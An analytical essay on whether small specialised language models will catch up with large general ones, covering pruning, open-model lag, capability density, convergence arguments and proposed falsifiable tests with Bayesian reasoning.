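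The experiment shows that training on a wider range of tasks can be necessary for learning a narrow one. But the other tasks were exactly the components of the narrow one, so the result is better evidence for teaching prerequisites than for breadth in general. A developer who knew the prerequisites of contract law could train a small model on those and leave out protein chemistry. Nobody has a complete list of those prerequisites, though, and training on everything is a way to include them without knowing what they are.

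Michaud and colleagues describe their task as fairly contrived, and they point out that self-driving cars don't need to learn from a broad collection of text. AlphaFold and GraphCast are also narrow systems that learned without one. How broad a model's training data needs to be probably varies a great deal between fields.

### Cutting a small model out of a large one

A developer could instead train a broad model and then prune it, removing the parts that a narrow job doesn't need. Pruning would be easy if one group of neurons handled Python and another handled recipes.

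Michaud and colleagues pruned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to specialise it in predicting Python code. They removed the parts they estimated contributed least to this task, then trained the rest on more Python. This worked much better than training a new small model directly or distilling one from an 8-billion-parameter Llama, for the same final size and amount of Python text. The comparison favours pruning somewhat, because the pruned model had already received all of Llama's general training.

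Removing parts at random worked about as well after some further training, so the network's knowledge of Python doesn't seem to sit in separate parts that this method can find. In the experiments with ones and zeros, pruning for one skill often left another partly intact, because the two shared neurons. The researchers used simple pruning methods, and better ones might separate skills more cleanly. They also didn't test the Python models on anything else.

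Some researchers suggest that the prospects for narrow AI depend on what a large model has learned. If it has learned many task-specific mechanisms, developers should be able to transfer the useful ones to a small model. If its ability comes from a single general method, an equally strong narrow model may be hard to make. In either case, pruning starts with a broadly trained model.

### How long small models take to catch up

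The best-known estimates of the lag are for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Many of these models are very large, so the estimates measure access to frontier ability more than the performance of small models.

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open model had trailed the frontier by an average of four months since January. For each day, its researchers found the latest date on which the record-holder was not significantly better than that day's best open model. When they instead required the open model to have a higher estimated score than the older model, the lag rose to six months. The six-month figure is probably better, because the average gap was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the frontier covers in about six and a half months at 15 points a year.

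| Comparison with the frontier | Lag |
|---|---|
| Open models on the ECI, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Open models on the ECI, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Open models on cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Open models on photos of furniture assembly, September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Models that fit on one gaming chip, 2025 | 6 to 12 months |

The figures for cybersecurity and furniture come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The furniture test measures visual and spatial reasoning, which fewer developers are likely to have trained for. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the LessWrong forum, estimates that the gap is almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones. But private tests may overstate the gap if the people who run them use hosting companies whose copies of the open models perform worse than the originals.

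#### One model's catch-up time

OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024, and it scored 52 on the version of Artificial Analysis's index that Epoch AI used. Nearly eight months later, on 29 July 2025, Alibaba released Qwen3 30B-A3B-2507, which scored 53 and runs on a gaming chip that cost under $2,500.

The small model still trailed o1 on some tests. It scored 71% to o1's 75% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 81% to o1's 84% on MMLU-Pro. The frontier had also advanced, with Grok 4 scoring 68 on the index three weeks earlier. The best model that fitted on such a chip was 20 points behind the frontier when o1 came out and 15 points behind at the end of July 2025.

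A model can therefore match one from only a few months earlier and still be well behind the best current model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives a more recent example, looking at open models of any size. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a newer version of the index, matching a closed model from only 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60.

Qwen3 30B-A3B-2507 is a small generalist, so this isn't evidence for specialisation. A small model might trail a large one by a steady lag because it learns from the large one, or because the developers of both adopt the same improvements and size gives the large model a constant advantage. The lag therefore doesn't prove that the small model depends on the large one. If work at the frontier stopped, small models would stall only if they had been learning from large ones.

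### How fast the required size falls

*Densing Law of LLMs* (2024), from a group at Tsinghua University, measures progress by what each parameter can do. A model's "capability density" is the number of parameters a reference model would need for the same performance, divided by the number the model has. If a 4-billion-parameter model performs as well as an 8-billion-parameter reference model, its density is 2. The group fitted

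ln(highest density so far) = A × time + B

to 29 open models and found that density doubled about every 3.3 months, as *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026) also reports. At that rate, performance that needed 100 billion parameters would need only 8 billion a year later.

Other estimates of falling requirements are slower, partly because they measure different things:

| Requirement for fixed performance | Annual improvement |
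|---|---|
| Parameters, from the Densing Law | 12-fold |
| Price of using a model, from a cautious estimate | 9-fold |
| Training compute, if it halves every eight months | 2.8-fold |

A developer can raise density by training a small model on much more text, as Meta did with Llama-3 8B. This reduces the number of parameters needed but not necessarily the training compute. Prices also fall when chips improve or companies accept lower profits. The Tsinghua group acknowledges that nobody can yet measure a model's absolute capability, so the densities it reports are relative and depend on the benchmarks used.

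Factual knowledge is an exception to the Densing Law. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested it in 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. The law implies that accuracy at a fixed model size should have risen by about 15 percentage points a year, but the observed rise was under 2 points a year, statistically indistinguishable from zero. A model with ten times the parameters scored about 15 points higher. The paper attributes the rise in density on reasoning tests to more efficient use of parameters for language and procedures.

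A small model can catch up with a large one much more easily on algebra than on obscure facts. A company can partly make up for the missing facts by letting the small model search a database, provided the model can generate suitable queries.

### The argument that the gap will close

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that small and large models will converge because the returns to compute diminish. They compare a developer who spends $1,000 on every training run with one whose spending starts at $1,000 and grows 3.57-fold a year. Chips improve 1.4-fold a year and algorithms 2.8-fold, and both developers benefit equally. The loss is

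loss = 1.7 + 1,070 × C^−0.155

where C is compute adjusted for better algorithms. At 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, both start with 10²⁰ FLOP. The formula then gives:

| Years | Ratio of spending | Reducible loss, fixed budget | Reducible loss, growing budget | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3 | 45 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 580 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 340,000 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
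| 20 | 110 billion | 0.01 | practically 0 | 0.01 |

The gap peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks, even though the ratio of spending keeps growing, because the larger developer has almost no reducible loss left. With Kaplan's lower exponent for compute, the peak comes after about ten years. On a benchmark with a maximum score, the gap also opens and then closes, but it stays open longer when a task requires several correct answers in a row.

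A buyer who only wants to run a model benefits sooner. If a tenfold fall in running costs lets the buyer use a model ten times as large, that model takes about a hundred times as much compute to train.

Data from the time only partly support the argument. Gundlach and colleagues found that by May 2025, the best MMLU-Pro score among models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had moved much closer to the overall record. When they compared models by number of parameters, the results were inconclusive, and the gap seemed to be constant or growing.

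A small gap in loss can also remain noticeable. By one estimate, when the gap between two models is widest, an ideal judge would need on average about 13 tokens of text to tell with 95% confidence which model predicts it better. After 20 years, the judge would need about 220 tokens, which is still only a long paragraph.

The argument assumes both models learn from the same fixed body of human text. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether it applies to reinforcement learning and synthetic data, where a model can learn things people never wrote down. They also make an exception for competition, since a slightly better player may win most games.

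### When a small difference is worth a lot

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, shows that whether small models catch up with large ones depends on how a buyer values performance. The gap eventually closes if the measure of performance has a maximum, but otherwise closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which itself grows extremely slowly.

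The same two models can converge on one measure and diverge on another. Imagine that a small model gets 1% of steps wrong and a large one 0.1%. Some years later, the small model's error rate has fallen tenfold and the large one's a hundredfold:

| | Small model, before | Large model, before | Small model, later | Large model, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors per step | 1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
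| Success on a 10-step task | 90.4% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.99% |
| Longest task with 50% success | 69 steps | 693 steps | 693 steps | 69,000 steps |

The large model's advantage on ten-step tasks has fallen from nearly nine percentage points to one, but the longest project it can handle has grown from ten times the length of the small model's to a hundred times. METR's time horizon also measures how long a task a model can handle. If error falls with compute in the same way as reducible loss, halving the error takes roughly 90 times the training compute, so a large advantage on long tasks may still require a great deal of compute.

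A chess program on a cheap phone can beat the world champion, so a person who wants an unbeatable opponent doesn't need a supercomputer, though someone entering a tournament for chess programs might want one. Fogelson and colleagues expect small models to catch up in some fields and large ones to stay ahead in others. This seems right, and it fits Raffel's point about models that are good enough. The convergence argument is weakest for contests such as cyberattacks, where a slight lead can decide who succeeds.

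Convergence can also take a long time, even where it is certain in theory. Fogelson and colleagues note that frontier companies may keep their best methods secret, which would slow the improvement of small models. If the largest gains from new algorithms appear only at scale, as Gundlach's earlier work suggests, the gap between small and large models will stay wider for longer.

### Designs that combine size and specialisation

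A mixture of experts makes a large model more like a small one in the computation it needs to run. Many of its layers contain a set of sub-networks, called experts, and a small router. The router scores the experts for each token, the few with the highest scores process it, and the layer combines their outputs. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, for example, uses 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters for each token.

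Developers train the router and the experts together and don't normally assign an expert to law or chemistry, so a company couldn't take one expert out and use it as a small legal model.

Small versions of a model can score close to large ones on benchmarks. In Epoch AI's May 2026 data, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus, with 397 billion parameters and 17 billion active, scored 146.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Qwen 3.5 Flash, released nine days later with 35 billion parameters and 3 billion active, scored 144.9. The gap was wider between OpenAI's GPT-5.4, at 156.1, and its mini version, at 148.7, a difference equal to about half a year of progress at the recent rate. It is unclear how much the training of either small model relied on the larger one.

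Routing can also happen between separate models, with a program sending each request to a small model, a specialist or a large general model. Suppose the small model can answer 80% of requests correctly, and the large one can answer these and another 15%. A perfect router would send the large model only the 20% that the small model would get wrong, and 95% of all answers would be right, compared with 83% if the router sent it a random 20%. The savings therefore depend on recognising which requests the small model will fail, and for hard requests this may be nearly as difficult as answering them.

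A system that routes each task to one of several models can score higher on average than any of those models, because a specialist may be the best at its own task. But routing doesn't help with a problem that needs skills none of the models has, and solving it requires improving one of them.

Laboratories also specialise their own general models, which can reduce the general ability of small ones. In Epoch AI's data, the coding version of Qwen2.5 14B scored 55.6% on MMLU-Pro, while the general version scored 63.7%. At 32 billion parameters, the gap was smaller, at 6 points. At the frontier, OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3 Codex scored 155.9 on Epoch AI's general index in February 2026, two points above GPT-5.2. The general model GPT-5.4 scored about the same as GPT-5.3 Codex a month later. However, the index might not show a loss of ability outside programming and mathematics.

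## Observations that would tell the views apart

GPT-5.3 Codex is a large general model that OpenAI specialised for programming, so supporters of both views can cite its success as evidence. Arguments like this continue partly because hardly anyone has said in advance which results would count against their own view.

### Turning the views into claims that can fail

*Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) divides the scaling hypothesis into a weak and a strong version. In the weak version, a model's loss on text it hasn't seen falls as a power law in training compute. In the strong version, new cognitive abilities also emerge suddenly and without warning as the loss falls. Gwern used "weak" and "strong" for a different distinction, so "loss claim" and "abilities claim" are clearer names.

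They argue that the loss claim is falsifiable, because the loss might stop falling, but that the abilities claim isn't. If a larger model gains an ability, people count it as a success for scaling, and if it doesn't, the ability may still turn up in the next model.

In November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports the loss of its pretrained models. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and is now below 0.8. Pachocki writes that it wasn't clear beforehand which abilities would appear at these values. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he expects more to appear between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be. Almost any result would fit that forecast, but he could make it testable by naming 20 tasks that current models fail and predicting how many the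 next model will complete.

Even the claim about loss can be tested only if the forecaster fixes all the constants before the run. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin give an exponent between 0.1 and 0.35, but in 2020 Kaplan's team had already measured 0.050 for compute. If the loss flattens out, a defender of the claim can also raise E, the loss floor in Hoffmann's formula, and fit the curve again.

The abilities claim can be made more exact, at least for simple abilities. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) describes registered forecasts of when small language models acquire induction, the ability to continue a pattern from earlier in the text. In two families of models, a warning sign appeared before the ability. In one family, the sign was present at 8 billion tokens of training and the ability at 12 billion. In the other, the figures were 1 billion and 21 billion. The sign was therefore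 a poor guide to how soon the ability would follow.

The researchers had also defined success as reaching half of each run's highest score, but a single outlier late in training made that definition useless. They switched to fixed scores, which is good practice for any test of this kind.

The specialist view has the same weakness as the abilities claim. If a small legal model loses to a general one, a supporter can say that its data was poor or that it wasn't specialised enough. If a giant model wins, the supporter can credit the narrow tasks in its RL. Supporters of new ideas can similarly decide afterwards that whatever worked was a new idea. These versions could fail:

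- **Large-model view:** By the end of 2028, developers will have correctly forecast the scores of most general models that use at least ten times their predecessors' compute. Such models will hold the records in at least seven of ten fields named today.
- **Specialist view:** By the same date, models with under a tenth of the leading general model's active parameters will hold the records in at least seven of those fields. Their developers will have trained them without any larger model's outputs.
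- **New-ideas view:** Neither will happen unless developers replace next-token prediction as the main stage of training.

These are strict versions, and the first two could both be false, for instance if large specialist models set most of the records. The new-ideas claim would then be true, but that would give the new-ideas view little support, because this could happen without any new kind of model succeeding.

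### How much one result should change someone's mind

Bayes' rule gives the answer. For two rival views,

new odds = old odds × (probability of the result on view A ÷ probability of the result on view B)

Suppose a result has a probability of 0.8 if the large-model view is right and 0.4 if the specialist view is right. Observing that result doubles the odds in favor of the large-model view. Someone who thought the two views equally likely would now favor the large-model view at two to one, or about 67%. Someone who started at three to one against it would still be at three to two against it.

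In this example, a failure would have been stronger evidence than a success. The probability of failure is 0.2 on the large-model view and 0.6 on the specialist view, so the odds would have become three to one for the specialist view.

The 67% figure also depends on assuming that one of the two views is right. If someone instead starts with 40% on each and 20% on the new-ideas view, and the result has the same probability under the new-ideas view as under the specialist view (0.4), the updated figures are 57% for the large-model view, 29% for the specialist view and 14% for the new-ideas view.

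### Evidence that fits every view

A result with a probability of 0.95 on one view and 0.90 on the other changes even odds to only 1.06 to one. It would take about 13 independent results like that to match the single result above. Several kinds of evidence that people often cite are about this weak:

- **A small new model beats a large old one.** Better data and methods would produce this whichever view is right.
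- **Capital spending rises.** This shows what companies and lenders expect. They could be wrong, and popular small models would need data centres too.
- **A benchmark reaches its maximum.** The test has run out of hard questions. Large general models, small specialists and new architectures could all do this.
- **The price per token falls.** This happens for large and small models alike.

The observations in the next table should separate the views better.

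| Observation | Large-model view | Specialist view | New-ideas view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores of the next large run, forecast from its compute | Close to the forecast, with a substantial gain | Gains smaller than the forecast | Loss on forecast, but scores on unfamiliar problems fall short |
| Specialists and generalists with equal compute | Generalist catches up or wins as budgets grow | Specialist keeps its lead | Both level off on unfamiliar problems |
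| Specialists without a larger teacher | Well behind specialists that had one | About as good, and level with the best general model | No clear prediction |
| Small and large models on long tasks | Large model stays several times ahead or pulls away | Gap closes | Both stall |
| New records in science and mathematics | Mostly from the latest general models | Mostly from small specialised systems | Few until a new kind of system arrives |

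### Forecasting the next large run

Marin, an open project run by the non-profit Open Athena, has carried out a public version of this test. In August 2026 it began training a mixture of experts with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active. The run's planned compute was about 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, according to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026). That is 27 times the compute of the largest Delphi run and about an eighth of Epoch's estimate for GPT-4.

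The team first trained four smaller models with about 1% of the final compute, then published a forecast of the large model's loss on Paloma, a standard set of evaluation texts. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) says the forecast came from runs 300 times smaller. Dial's *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (2026) reports that two earlier Marin runs of about 10²³ FLOP finished within 1% of their targets.

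A 1% error on a loss of 2 is 0.02. In the worked Chinchilla example, a hundredfold increase in compute lowered the loss by 0.09 to 0.12, so an error of 0.02 would be between a sixth and a quarter of the gain. The pass mark should therefore be set relative to the predicted improvement, not the total loss.

The test is also one-sided. Open Athena said it would keep improving the model during the run and called its forecast a lower bound on performance. Dial's chart marks several changes along the way, including an update to the training data. Beating the forecast therefore wouldn't confirm the scaling law, though falling short of it would be strong evidence against the law. Pretraining finished on 5 November.

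Outsiders have tested forecasts on the same run. Li and Liu (2026), in *Meta Models*, froze a forecast on 25 August, using the four small models and the first 4% of the large run. Over the next 14 measurements, its average error was 0.022, compared with 0.058 for Marin's own scaling law. Using only the small models gave an average error of 0.079, so the early part of the large run evidently helped a great deal. But all 14 measurements came from the first 15% of training, so they don't test the forecast of the final loss.

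A forecast used to test these views should cover task scores as well as loss. As described in Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the Delphi team first predicts the probabilities that a model will give to correct answers, then converts them into scores with an S-curve fitted to other developers' models.

A reasonable test would use a training run with at least ten times the compute of any model used to fit the forecast, and ten tasks named beforehand. The forecast would pass if its average error was at most a quarter of the predicted gain. The tasks should be new because, as Zhang and colleagues note, training on tasks like those in the test can make scores look more predictable than they are. To support the large-model view, the gain would also have to be substantial. A correct forecast that ten times the compute will add one ECI point would be evidence for predictability but against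 the large-model view.

Forecasters should also publish an interval based on how far earlier forecasts missed. *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, shows in a simulation that the usual confidence intervals are too narrow when a scaling law is extended to more compute.

#### What the laboratories would have to disclose

Hall (2026) says in the *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that Marin documents the whole run in public, including its architecture, data and predicted loss. A frontier laboratory doesn't need to publish all of this. It could give an outside auditor a sealed forecast before training, then reveal it afterwards along with the compute it used for pretraining and RL. The auditor would also need the results of the small runs, to check that the laboratory hadn't made several forecasts and revealed only the best one.

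The laboratories have started to publish some of this. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve in response to Pachocki. But both companies plot loss against time, so outsiders can't use the charts to test a law that relates loss to compute. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, each company also measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

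The curves do show that a forecast based only on pretraining loss wouldn't be enough. ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports these figures from Kaplan's article, with scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A forecaster who used loss alone would have ranked GPT-4.5 first. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, adds that OpenAI's chart shows little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart.

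Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which is under a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4 from 2025, and that many used much less. This upper bound is useful, but fitting a curve would require exact figures for each model.

### Specialists and generalists with equal compute

A university group could run this test without help from the frontier laboratories. It could choose ten fields and train one general model and ten specialists at 10²¹, 10²² and 10²³ FLOP. All the models should get the same examples of the test tasks, and the other conditions of a fair comparison should also hold. The general model's training mix should include each field's data, or the test would measure access to data instead of breadth.

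"Equal compute" can mean two things here. If each specialist gets as much compute as the generalist, the test shows whether breadth helps or hurts. If the ten specialists split the generalist's compute, it shows how a developer who needs to cover all ten fields should spend its money. The same models can be used for both tests, because ten specialists trained with 10²² FLOP each use as much compute in total as one generalist trained with 10²³.

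A run of 10²³ FLOP takes about 69,000 chip-hours if each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, that is about $210,000, so the 11 largest models would cost roughly $2.3 million, and the smaller ones would add about a tenth to that. The specialist view would pass if its models led by at least three percentage points in seven of the ten fields at the largest budget, and if the lead was no smaller than at the next-largest budget. A shrinking lead would favour the large-model view, though someone would still have to repeat the test at a larger scale.

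Open Athena reports that its genomic model with 1 billion parameters is competitive with Evo 2, which has 40 billion, after about 1,980 times less training compute. This doesn't settle which view is right, because both models work on DNA, so the comparison provides evidence about size and training method but not about breadth.

### Specialists without a larger teacher

A developer could train three copies of the same small model. The first would learn only from human writing and from answers checked by a program or laboratory experiment. The second would also learn from a model of its own size, and the third from a frontier model. For the first two copies, the developer could not use a larger model at any stage, including to choose the training data or write the answer key. Recent web text contains a lot of model output, so the first copy should use text from before ChatGPT, or data such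 as measured protein structures.

The specialist view would gain support if the first copy got at least 90% of the third copy's improvement over the untrained starting point and matched a general model from the past six months. If it got less than half, small models in that field would seem to depend on large ones for their progress. Results in between wouldn't settle much. Direct training can match distillation on loss when there is enough text and compute, so the test should focus on long reasoning, where nobody knows whether it can.

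An open project like Marin could run this. Laboratories that sell small models could help by listing every model whose outputs they used in training.

### The gap on long tasks

METR or AISI could measure the time horizons of a small and a large model released by the same developer in the same month, then repeat this with new models every six months. If the ratio of the large model's horizon to the small one's doubles over two years, the large model's lead is growing, and if the ratio halves, the lead is shrinking. The testers should give both models the same budget in dollars, so that the small one can reason for longer, and should include small models that developers have fine-tuned for the kind of tasks being tested.

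METR's uncertainty interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran about threefold in each direction. A change in the ratio between two dates depends on four such measurements. If their errors were independent, the uncertainty would be about ninefold (3 to the power of √4), too large to detect a doubling or a halving. Using the same tasks for all four models would cancel much of the error, but the testers would also need many more long tasks than METR has. The laboratories would have to publish each model's total and active parameter counts and say whether the small model learned from the large one.

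### Who sets the records in science and mathematics

A committee could name 100 open problems in advance, covering mathematics, biology and other sciences, and record whether each of the first 20 solutions came from a general model alone, a small specialist model alone, or a general model using specialist tools. For solutions in the last group, the committee should repeat the work once without the tools and once with an older general model, to see which change worsens the results more.

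If 15 of the 20 solutions depended mainly on one kind of system, that would be good evidence for the corresponding view. If each solution were equally likely to depend on either kind, a given kind would account for 15 or more by chance about 2% of the time. If hardly any solutions appeared by the end of 2028, that would help LeCun's case.

Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI had given its models open mathematics problems for over a year, and that after an upgrade to a model with a loss of about 0.76, answers to long-standing questions began to arrive one after another. The timing suggests that the improvement came from the general model. But OpenAI chose the problems and gave its account afterwards. To judge the result, outsiders would need a list of every problem it tried, including the failures, with the number of attempts, the compute and the amount of human help.

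### Several records from one model

A new frontier model often breaks many records on the same day. These records mostly have the same cause, so their odds can't be multiplied as if each were a separate result.

Suppose a release is either strong or ordinary. The probability that it is strong is 0.8 on the large-model view and 0.4 on the specialist view. A strong model breaks any given record 90% of the time and an ordinary one 20% of the time. One broken record then has a probability of

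0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76 on the large-model view

0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48 on the specialist view

A single broken record is 1.58 times as likely on the large-model view as on the specialist view. Multiplying that ratio across four records would give odds of 6.3 to one, but the records aren't independent. The probability of breaking all four is 0.525 on the large-model view and 0.263 on the specialist view, which gives odds of only 2 to one. The four records make it nearly certain that the model is strong, but a strong model was only twice as likely on the large-model view, so a hundred more records from the same release would barely change the odds.

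Some of the records also overlap. Epoch AI includes METR's time horizons, OSWorld 2.0 and WeirdML among the inputs to the ECI, so a model that does well on them automatically gets a higher ECI. Releases from different laboratories are more independent, but not completely, because researchers change jobs and companies copy one another's methods.

### Forecasting questions and surveys

In an expert survey reported by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in March 2025, about three quarters of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. This suggests wide support for the new-ideas view at that time. But the question didn't cover specialist models, and a model can fall short of AGI while still improving predictably with compute. "Current AI approaches" is also vague, since reinforcement learning was a much smaller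 part of training then.

Questions about the date of AGI separate the views even less. A person might give a late date because they think chips will run short, buyers will prefer small models or nobody has found the right architecture. Pachocki's forecast that an avalanche of basic advances in pretraining could come "as soon as 2027" is hard to test, because it would remain true if none came until 2035.

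Questions like these would be more useful:

- Will a developer publish, before training, a forecast for a general model of at least 10²⁶ FLOP, and will its average error on ten named tasks be at most a quarter of the predicted gain, by 31 December 2028?
- On 31 December 2028, in how many of ten named fields will a model with under 10 billion parameters, trained without any larger model's outputs, hold the record on a private test?
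- In December 2028, will the ratio between the 50% time horizons of the best model and the best model with under 10 billion parameters be higher than in December 2026, on the same set of tasks?
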